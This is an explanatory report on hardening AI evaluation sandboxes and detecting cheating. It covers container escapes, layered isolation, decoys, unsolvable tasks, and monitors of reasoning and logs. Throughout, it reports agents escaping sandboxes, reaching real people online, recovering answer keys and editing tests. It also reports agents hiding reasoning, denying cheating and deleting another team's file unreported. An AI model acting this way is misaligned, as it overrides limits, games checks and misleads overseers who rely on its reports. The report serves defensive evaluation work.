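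AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation work by October 1, after tightening its internet controls and starting to monitor tests as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test, whereas cyber ranges previously had it by default. Anthropic's rules for outside testers also prohibit internet access by default. When a test of an unreleased model needs a connection, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

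The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage risk. AISI had relied largely on both, expecting the models' training to cover what the instructions left out. In its October account of the incident, AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

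## Hardening the harness

If a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, its operators need barriers that a skilled hacker cannot easily cross. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all changed their harnesses since July 2026, and METR publishes detailed documentation of its own. Most of the protections are standard computer security, and each addresses a failure that has already occurred:

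| Protection | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A virtual machine around each run, instead of a container alone | OpenAI's agents took control of a host machine |
| Separate environments for the agent, the target and the grader | An agent in an OpenAI training task reached the hidden original and copied it |
| No logins or services shared between runs | OpenAI's agents turned a package service into a message board |
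| Several independent barriers to the internet | Flaws in that one service let the agents go online |
| A check of the isolation before each run | Some of Irregular's tests were online about half a year before anyone noticed |
| A check that the task is solvable | Faulty prompts led some of AISI's agents to think they had to go out of scope |
| Authority to stop a run | OpenAI staff let a run continue in June after an alert |

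### How much a container protects

Many developers run agents in ordinary containers because they are fast and work with most software. But containers normally share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an agent that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the hardware, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor to control the host.

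*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures how well models break out of containers. In its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, the model runs commands in a container inside a virtual machine. The flag is in the virtual machine but outside the container, so the model has to break out of the container to get it. A model that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine, away from the evaluator's own systems.

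The benchmark has 18 public tasks. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs each container, and six the kernel. The designers deliberately put a weakness in every task. These weaknesses range from a careless setting to a kernel flaw that would take an experienced professional an hour or two to exploit. The prompt instructs the model to escape but does not identify the weakness. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own use, according to its paper *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

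Each model made five attempts at every task. The first group could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million:

| Model | Token limit | Attempts that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
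| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped every time on the two easiest of the five difficulty levels, about 40% of the time on the middle level, and never on the two hardest. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, so the public tasks can no longer measure how much better its successors are.

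Part of the rise comes from the larger budget. The newer models could use 40 times as many tokens, and Marchand and colleagues found that success increased steadily with the number of tokens. However, 84% may understate Mythos Preview's ability, because in all 14 of its failed attempts it had crashed its own sandbox and could not continue.

These results show that a container gives little protection once its operators have made a mistake. Because every task has a known weakness, they do not measure how likely a model is to escape from a well-configured container with up-to-date software. AISI says the simpler mistakes can easily arise in improvised test harnesses and fast-moving prototypes. Marchand and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat an ordinary container as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum,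 with further container restrictions inside it.

The benchmark shows that an extra layer can introduce weaknesses of its own. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag, two of which relied on default login settings in the virtual machine meant to make the test safe. The benchmark does not test whether models can defeat the hypervisor.

### Layers that fail separately

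In OpenAI's incident, one layer of defense held after another had failed. On July 9, two agents independently took control of the virtual machine around their test containers. When one of them tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, the package service, which had separate permission to access the internet.

The network controls were therefore only as strong as Artifactory. If two barriers each fail in 1 run out of 100, and they fail independently, both fail in 1 run out of 10,000. But if both also depend on a service that an agent can subvert in 1 run out of 1,000, the combined risk rises to about 1 in 900, nearly all of it from the service. Even without a shared service, the failures may not be independent, because an agent skilled enough to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the next.

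OpenAI's changes address this dependence. From July 20, it required its research containers to run inside small virtual machines, and it then removed Artifactory from that environment. High-risk tests now have separate network controls for the sandbox and for the whole cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop an agent from changing its own network boundary, even if it has taken over a machine inside it.

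Layers can also separate the agent from the scoring. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a platform in which a trusted program outside the sandbox calls the model and keeps the access keys. The machines in one run cannot contact those in another, and evaluators can cut the grader or the hidden tests off from the network entirely. However, agents in different runs could still leave each other messages on an outside website if they can all write to it, as AISI's agents did on GitHub.

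AISI uses a similar arrangement. Its testing framework, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands in. But results have to come back out, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox. Separation limits the connection between agent and grader but cannot remove it, because a grader has to read something the agent produced.

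### AISI's guidance and a test of its own sandbox

AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, with guidance on how much isolation a test needs. The guidance asks evaluators to consider three things separately:

- Tooling covers which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- Host isolation covers whether the model could escape to the machine that runs the sandbox.
- Network isolation covers which outside systems the model can contact.

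The toolkit offers two ways to run containers, and a virtual machine option for high-risk tests. The person responsible for an evaluation and its technical lead are meant to choose the protections case by case.

It makes sense to treat the three separately, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. AISI ran its July tests in virtual machines, but agents still reached real people over the open network. AISI had published the guidance almost a year earlier, so its mistake was in judging how much network isolation the test needed.

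In April 2026, AISI reported an exercise on what an agent can learn about its surroundings from inside a sandbox. Staff gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, outside network access only through internal relays to language models, and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. The agent identified AISI and an employee, and worked out which cloud provider AISI used and how AISI routed requests to models. It also found a list of more than a thousand model names and used it to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research.

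AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Knowing how a system works makes it easier to attack, so these leaks are a security risk. The agent's success also suggests that evaluators will struggle to predict which details reveal information. But AISI had told the agent to look for this information, so the exercise provides little evidence of how often agents would do so unprompted.

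AISI also worries that an agent that recognises a test may deliberately perform badly. Removing every revealing detail may not help, since an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test. In hacking evaluations, an empty environment probably adds little to this risk, because the prompt often tells the model that it is in an exercise. SandboxEscapeBench, for example, describes its task as an escape game.

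### Checks before a run

Anthropic now requires every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows internally. The company says the July incidents showed that it was relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

Before a test, the evaluator should have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. If the model succeeds, it has to stop and report. People should supervise this exercise closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, much as in SandboxEscapeBench. Anthropic recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

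Because this check depends on the new model's effort and honesty, people and other models should examine the sandbox too.

A harness can also be built to block a test when a protection is missing. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes a "strict" setting that blocks the internet unless the evaluator names what the agent may reach, and stops the test from starting if any of its controls is unavailable. With a setting like this, a misunderstanding such as the one between Anthropic and Irregular would be more likely to stop a test than to connect it to the internet. Strict is the default only if the operator makes it so. At the "standard" level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and network access is set by the task itself. METR also advises evaluators to start with one small run and check what the sandbox can reach.

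Evaluators also have to check that the task is solvable, since agents that cannot solve a task as intended often look for another way. Anthropic requires outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. SandboxEscapeBench has a reference solution for every task. Its designers had a model run these solutions, which confirmed that the harness recorded a success when it should.

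That method works only for tasks that somebody has already solved, which rules out many of ExploitGym's. Removing the tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved would have eliminated most of what the agents discussed on the message board, but also the tasks that could best reveal a jump in skill. Keeping only solved tasks also leaves evaluators with stored solutions to protect. A reasonable compromise is to keep unsolved tasks but run them under tighter isolation, with shorter limits and a way for the model to report that it is stuck.

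A task can also become impossible during a run. When newer models crashed their sandboxes on SandboxEscapeBench, some tried to tell the evaluators and others guessed at flags. Neither response caused harm, but a harness that detects a crash can end the run before an agent tries something worse.

Tighter isolation can make a task impossible, as it did in May for the OpenAI agents whose tasks needed online files. METR's strict setting partly avoids this by blocking any task that requires internet access from starting when the evaluator has allowed none. But if the evaluator allows some sites and forgets one that the task needs, METR's platform gives no warning, and the agent's connections to that site fail.

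These checks take a lot of work. In April 2026, Anthropic paused other changes to its training environments for about a month while it repaired them, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Evaluations use different tasks, but there is little reason to expect them to be free of such faults.

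### Authority to stop a run

OpenAI's staff could have stopped its agents sooner. In June they let a run continue after an alert, and on July 19 they were slow to act on another.

Under OpenAI's new rules, the people who receive the most severe alerts can end the experiment. They are expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If these rules had applied on July 19 and the alert had immediately reached someone with that authority, that person would have been expected to pause the experiment by about 12:33 UTC, five hours before the shutdowns began.

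The rule also means that staff now have to make a case for letting a run continue, whereas in June they had to make a case for stopping it. That should help when nobody yet understands a new behaviour. But the rule applies only to alerts that OpenAI classes as severe, and a message board might not have seemed severe in June.

Half an hour is also a long time for agents that work at machine speed. OpenAI is developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds, and tools to halt every run of a particular task or type of agent at once. Anthropic's rules require a monitor that alerts a person and ends the run when the model goes out of scope. These measures all depend on detecting the problem. AISI acted quickly on its alert, but by then its agents had been going out of scope for up to three days.

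### Whether hardening solves the problem

Hardening would have prevented much of the harm in the summer of 2026. A closed network would have kept the models in Irregular's and AISI's tests from reaching outsiders, unless the models had found a way through it. SandboxEscapeBench also suggests that correcting simple mistakes is worthwhile, since models exploit those most reliably.

But hardening cannot prove that a harness has no unknown flaws. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped in July. Even if a model makes 1,000 independent escape attempts and all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the chance of escape is below about 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, a benchmark with 898 runs could still have two or three escapes. The estimate also applies only to that model and that version of the harness, and would be too low if the model tried harder during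 the real test.

In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single service or machine, and aims to limit how far the agent can go from there. It also plans to have its models search for weaknesses regularly, because routine changes to a system can reopen gaps that staff have closed.

This approach prevents harm better than it protects scores. An agent that breaks through one layer and finds the answer there has invalidated the result, even if the next layer keeps it off the internet. During SandboxEscapeBench's development, the virtual machine kept models away from real systems but also contained the flag, so unintended routes still produced passes.

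Hardening also has drawbacks, most obviously delay. OpenAI paused some of its training to secure its research systems, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Such delays are easy to justify after an incident, but they postpone the evidence developers need to choose safeguards for a new model.

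The protections can slow the tests. In one of METR's more secure configurations, a simple loop started about 35 programs per second, compared with about 410 in a less restricted configuration. The difference disappeared when 64 loops ran at once, so the effect depends on the task. If a test has a fixed time limit, a slower sandbox could lower a model's score even though its skill is the same.

Some protections make a test less realistic. METR's hardened sandboxes cannot use graphics processors, and some cannot run older 32-bit programs. In one configuration, internet connections go through a relay that accepts each one before contacting the destination. Every port on an outside machine therefore looks open, which interferes with finding the ports that really are open, a basic step in many attacks. METR advises evaluators to use a different configuration for tasks that need more network functionality.

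Changing the prompt takes much less work. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the prompt and agent software from its public products. This reduces how often a model tries to break out, but a model that does try is just as able to succeed. Evaluators would also need to check that the cautious prompt doesn't make the model give up on legitimate attacks, since that would lower the capability score.

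Differences in hardening make scores harder to compare. OpenAI's ExploitGym results apparently fell when the company moved to a more secure version of the benchmark, and other laboratories have made different changes. Shared software helps a little, and CAISI, METR and the safety group Apollo Research have all adopted parts of AISI's toolkit. But evaluators adjust the toolkit to each test, so two of them can use it with quite different restrictions. Common rules are also limited so far, because the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in 2026 are voluntary and Anthropic's requirements cover only organisations that test its models.

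The problem also affects comparisons between models and people. METR's platform cannot run tests with human participants at its strict level, because they would have no way to log in. If a model attempts the same task at that level, the sandbox may account for part of any gap between its score and the human scores.

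## Protected answers, decoys and unsolvable tasks

Evaluators cannot prove that a harness has no unknown flaws, so many also design the test itself so that cheating earns nothing or leaves a trace. The published devices give different warning signs, and for most of them a missing sign proves little:

| Device | Warning sign | What the sign shows | What its absence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected answer, stored where the model should not reach it | A log records that the model opened it | The model may have copied the answer | The log may have missed the access, or the model may have found a copy elsewhere |
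| Per-run flag, generated afresh for each run | The model submits a flag from another run | It remembered or copied that flag | It may have taken the correct flag from the harness instead of the target |
| Private test set, which the designers do not publish | The model does much better on the public tasks | It has probably seen those tasks or their answers | Both sets may have leaked, or the private set may be too small to reveal a gap |
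| Canary string, a unique marker in the test files | The model can reproduce the marker | Its training data included a marked file | The data may have included copies without the marker |
| Decoy answer, a planted false answer | The model submits it | It took the answer from somewhere it was not meant to use | It may have missed the decoy, recognised it or cheated another way |
| Route check, a review of how the model solved the task | The reviewer finds an unintended route | The pass is poor evidence of the intended skill | The reviewer may have made a mistake or believed a misleading transcript |
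| Unsolvable task, which only cheating can pass | The model passes | It broke the task's specification | It may still cheat on other kinds of task |

### Keeping answers from the model

Published answers can inflate scores. CAISI reports that the testing firm Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the firm blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

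Generating a new flag for each run makes published flags useless, but a model can still follow a write-up to get the new flag. New flags also don't stop a model that can work out the current one. ExploitGym generates fresh flags, yet OpenAI's agents learned to produce correct ones without exploiting their targets.

The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) uses fixed flags and relies on new tasks to limit memorisation. It introduced 15 original challenges, of which 11 were published and four kept private. A model that had memorised the public challenges should do worse on the private ones, but with only four private challenges, a single unusually easy or hard one could hide that gap or create a false one.

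*BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks, gets a clearer signal from the same comparison by planting a shortcut in the public test data and removing it from a private portion. If a model's score rises only on the public data, the gain came from the shortcut.

Evaluators can also add tests hidden from the agent, as CAISI suggests. These could catch a program written to fit only the visible tests. CAISI also suggests that designers share solution write-ups only on request, to keep them out of training data.

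### The recovered BrowseComp answers

The BrowseComp benchmark asks agents to find obscure information online, so evaluators cannot disconnect them from the internet. In early 2026, an Anthropic model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and recovered the protected answers, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents began to recognise the test only after processing about 30 million tokens, so a short trial run would probably not have revealed the problem.

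The effect on the scores was small. Anthropic improved its detection software, which then flagged 11 unintended solutions in Opus 4.6's best multi-agent result. When the company removed the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered only five of those questions correctly on the rerun.

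A corrected score also depends on whether evaluators mark flagged solutions wrong or rerun them. In the single-agent results, Anthropic marked newly flagged solutions wrong without rerunning them. It reran Opus 4.6's 11 flagged multi-agent solutions, which lowered the score by 0.24 points; marking them wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. Marking solutions wrong penalises cheating, while a rerun better estimates what the model can do without cheating. A capability evaluation needs the rerun score, provided that the evaluator has found all the leaks. Anthropic's original software had missed some of these cases.

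### Canary strings and route checks

Canary strings help detect contamination that happens before the test. Benchmark designers put a unique string in their files, and anyone can later check whether a model reproduces it. A model that does has trained on a marked file, although it may not remember the answers.

Abdelnabi and colleagues want evaluators to use the same idea during the test, by hiding random values in parts of the environment that an honest solver has no reason to read. An agent that reproduces one of these values has read something off limits, and they argue that nobody should trust its score.

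Route checks, such as ExploitGym's AI judge, examine how a model succeeded. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes reviewer models that can label a run an "unintended solution". At first these reviewers raised many false alarms on CTF tasks, whose designers hide flags in many ways. They became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. This fix is unavailable for tasks nobody has solved, which are often the ones where a pass matters most.

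A reviewer who sees only the transcript may do very badly. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, transcript and result for each of 40 runs, but no host logs. The model missed 65% of the runs that involved reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others, which is worse than chance. ExploitGym's judges did far better, probably because they also had the exploit files and answered a narrower question.

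### The case for decoys

Security staff have long used decoys against human intruders. A honeypot is a system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any contact with it is suspicious. Defenders also plant false passwords so that they know the password file has leaked if someone tries one. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies of such deception against AI agents have compared it with an equally secure system that has no decoys.

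A decoy answer lets evaluators detect cheating without interpreting the model's reasoning. If the false answer is distinctive enough, a model that submits it must have found it. In one CheatBench task, Phan and colleagues ask agents to count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye. The puzzles have roughly 900 to 1,100 pieces, but the checker accepts only a planted eight-digit number, which no honest count could produce.

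Some evaluators plant the real answer and log who opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method in text-based games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied it to 89 programming and command-line tasks, adding a folder to each with the true solution and the tests. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. Every recorded access is real, but the log misses cheating that avoids the folder, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. Unlike a decoy, a real answer can help the model pass, so evaluators have to discard those passes.

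Some planted falsehoods detect mistakes rather than cheating. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, returns plausible but false confirmation codes to agents that make common mistakes. Submitting one of these codes shows that the agent made a mistake, which may have been an honest one.

### Few decoys in hacking tests

Decoy flags seem to be rare in published tests of AI hacking skill. In May 2026, Abdelnabi and colleagues were still recommending that evaluators adopt hidden canaries. In the closest published case, Fetahaj, Shala and Rexha describe a server for a human CTF contest that gives suspected AI agents a planted flag and records it as a wrong answer. Their poster for the DEF CON hacking conference, *Don't Block — Bifurcate*, favors this over blocking the agents because an attacker who is blocked knows to adapt. The method is meant to protect the contest, not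 to measure what the agents can do.

Decoys are used more often to defend against AI attackers than to check whether an agent earned its score honestly. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), AgentSnare lured agents to an imitation machine on 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and none exploited the real target within three attempts. The Gingerbread House system moves suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the service and grades both copies, so its designers can tell an exploit that worked on the copy from one that failed. These experiments use hacking tasks to test a defence.

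One reason for the scarcity may be that hacking agents are supposed to search machines and try the passwords they find, so a decoy on the target could catch an agent that was doing its job. Falling for it might show poor judgement about traps, which is a weakness in a hacker but not cheating. Some evaluators may also use decoys without saying so, since publishing the details would make them easier to recognise.

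### Tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. One version changed a single expected result, and another added a test that conflicted with an existing one. The prompt told the model to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty tests, so a pass meant that the model had ignored the instructions.

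GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected result was wrong and 54% when two tests conflicted. On LiveCodeBench, which has smaller, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected result. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned its expected result.

Even here, a pass does not quite prove cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to satisfy unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the ordinary benchmark. Giving models read-only access to the tests avoided that loss but stopped only some of the cheating.

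These rates cannot be generalized to ordinary tasks. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in well under 1% of logs from the unaltered SWE-bench Verified. They examined different models under different conditions, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One such test also doesn't measure a general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran four newer models on ImpossibleBench, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four there, but it opened the planted files most often on Roth and colleagues' own benchmark. On a third test, EvilGenie, none of the four cheated more than 2% of the time.

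ImpossibleBench covers programming, not hacking. The impossible hacking tasks documented at OpenAI and AISI were either unsolvable by accident or set without anyone knowing whether a solution existed. These tasks led to some of the most serious misconduct on record, so a deliberately unsolvable hacking test would need very strong isolation.

### Recognised traps

A model that spots a decoy can avoid it and cheat elsewhere. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI penetration tester that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19% when it didn't. Models could learn such clues from published benchmarks.

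Developers can avoid training models to evade their traps by leaving the traps' results out of the reward. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, does this with its trip wires, which detect reward hacking. The model could still read about the trip wires elsewhere.

Phan and colleagues found that agents' suspicion of being tested did not seem to deter cheating. Agents cheated in 74.6% of runs in which they said they might be under test for honesty, and in 62.3% of other runs. But an agent that never found the bait had less reason to voice suspicion and less chance to cheat, which could explain the difference. The figures also don't capture suspicion that agents left unstated.

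A model may leave a decoy untouched simply because it did not look around much. Phan and colleagues record whether agents found the planted clue. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models, but they also cheated less often after finding one, so poor exploration explains only part of their lower cheating rates. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities.

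### Innocent contact

An agent may open a planted file while exploring, without realising it should not. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 read the solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The notice in the planted folder explained the files' purpose but did not forbid opening them.

Phan and colleagues count only a defined act as cheating, usually opening the answer file, so that agents aren't penalised for merely exploring. An agent that admits the act afterwards is still labelled as cheating. This is a strict judgement of the agent's honesty, but it is right for the score, because reading a solution can help the agent pass whether or not it admits doing so.

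Explicitly forbidding cheating helps to distinguish models that misunderstand the rules from models that disregard them. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. When Roth and colleagues told agents not to read the planted folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did in 16.3% of runs. Misunderstanding could explain much of the two GPT models' behaviour, but it is a poor explanation for that of the Gemini models.

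### Pressure from impossible tasks

A task with no honest solution may cause some of the cheating measured on it. Zhong and colleagues tested this by giving models a way to report a faulty task and end the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Most of the two OpenAI models' cheating on these tasks therefore depended on having no accepted way to give up.

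Phan and colleagues try to make success look possible because they think agents may treat an obviously impossible assignment as broken and try to repair it, which would not be cheating. When they reworded the chess prompt, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, which supports this view. An agent could still see their jigsaw task as broken, because the checker rejects the correct count.

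*BAITBENCH* gives the agent an honest way to finish every task. In one task, the data contain nothing to learn, and the right response is to report that. In the others, the data contain a real pattern, so the agent can complete them without the shortcut.

Agents sometimes cheat before they have tried every honest approach. In Roth and colleagues' runs with a general warning against unintended solutions, half of the agents that opened the planted files did so for the first time in the first quarter of the run. Many of them probably still had honest approaches left to try, although innocent exploration would also lead agents to open the files early.

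## Finding out that a run was compromised

A planted file catches only the agents that open it. To find other cheating, or a harness compromise that nobody set a trap for, evaluators have to examine the records of a run. They have five main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The order of the model's actions and the results it received | Activity the harness did not record, and entries the agent falsified |
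| Network and system logs | Connections and logins that no run should need | The purpose of a permitted connection, and cheating that stays inside the sandbox |
| Automated monitor | Suspicious runs among more transcripts than people can read | Behaviour its designers did not foresee, and harmful actions that come with a convincing excuse |
| Written reasoning | Why the model took a step, and whether it knew the rule | Steps for which the model wrote no reasoning |
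| The model's own report | Cheating the model is willing to describe | Anything the model leaves out or considers allowed |

Logs are most useful when a simple rule distinguishes allowed activity from violations. Irregular's tests should have had no outside connections, so a single one in the logs would have exposed the isolation error. Anthropic later acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In AISI's range test, by contrast, the agents had open internet access, so outside connections were normal.

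OpenAI's agents went online through a package service they had permission to use. A security tool's alert about unusual identity-related requests led staff to them on July 19, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning at the time.

### AISI's study of attempted cheating

In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often five models tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The models had to find flags in simulated environments, and nobody prompted them to cheat. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives the number of runs only for GPT-5.4. The other counts are calculated from the percentages.

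| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

Together, the models tried to cheat in 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be chance, but the gaps between neighbours in the table could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, for example, differ by only six runs. AISI also counts failed attempts to cheat, so the rates do not show how many passes were false.

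The Decoder reports that the GPT models cheated mostly by attacking systems other than the target and searching the internet for solutions, while the Claude models tended to bypass sandbox restrictions. Checking only for web searches would therefore have made the Claude models look better than they were.

AISI found the attempts with an AI monitor that read each run's full record of reasoning and actions. The monitor labelled individual actions as well as whole runs. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples people had found by hand.

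AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Testing the monitor on known examples cannot fully measure how often it misses cheating, because those examples include only cheating that people had recognised. If the monitor tends to miss the same cheating that people miss, its true miss rate is higher than the estimate.

The monitor may also miss more cheating by some models than by others, which could change the ranking. If it caught 90% of GPT-5.4's attempts but only half of Mythos Preview's, their true rates would be almost equal, at 15.7% and 15.6%. AISI's post does not give a miss rate for each model, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that all five models tried to cheat.

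False alarms would inflate the rates, so the rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. AISI does not say how many remained after its revisions. Monitors of this kind can raise many false alarms, as the AI judge in ScopeBench did.

### The model's own account

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged an action that AISI counted as cheating, they often presented it as allowed. AISI notes that some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules.

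A denial is weak evidence that a run was not compromised. An admission is more useful because a reviewer can check the transcript for the action it describes.

The model's answer can also depend heavily on the question. Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and asked the model whether it had authorisation. It answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The second question may have elicited information the model already had, or the model may just have agreed with what the question implied.

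Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary questioning and 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. When it acknowledged this, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic used AI graders to classify many of these answers and could not check them all by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

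### Gaps in written reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning avoids the need to question the model afterwards, but the reasoning may not include the cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases. The model uses adaptive reasoning, so it decides at each step how much reasoning to write, if any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

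Models sometimes considered the rules and cheated anyway. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether a step would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action. Monitoring that treats such doubts as a sign of restraint would misclassify this run.

OpenAI had a more encouraging experience. According to its technical report, its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive graders. This may be because an elaborate deception takes planning, while a web search takes a single action. If so, written reasoning will reveal complicated attacks on the harness more reliably than it reveals simple shortcuts.

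Training could make a model's written reasoning less reliable. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide what it is thinking, and it has since added technical safeguards.

### Gray Swan's tests of newer models

All five models in AISI's study now have successors. The newest broad comparison is in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan publicly launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Unlike AISI's tests, these scenarios involve ordinary tasks.

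GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

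The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because its definition includes crossing a boundary the agent should not cross, even if it doesn't steal an answer or deceive a grader.

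These rates are not comparable with AISI's, because the tasks and the method of counting both differ. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% therefore does not mean that OpenAI has almost eliminated the behaviour that AISI found in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra cheated often on CheatBench when the prompt did not warn against it. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had a high rate on both tests, so the results do not depend entirely on the benchmark.

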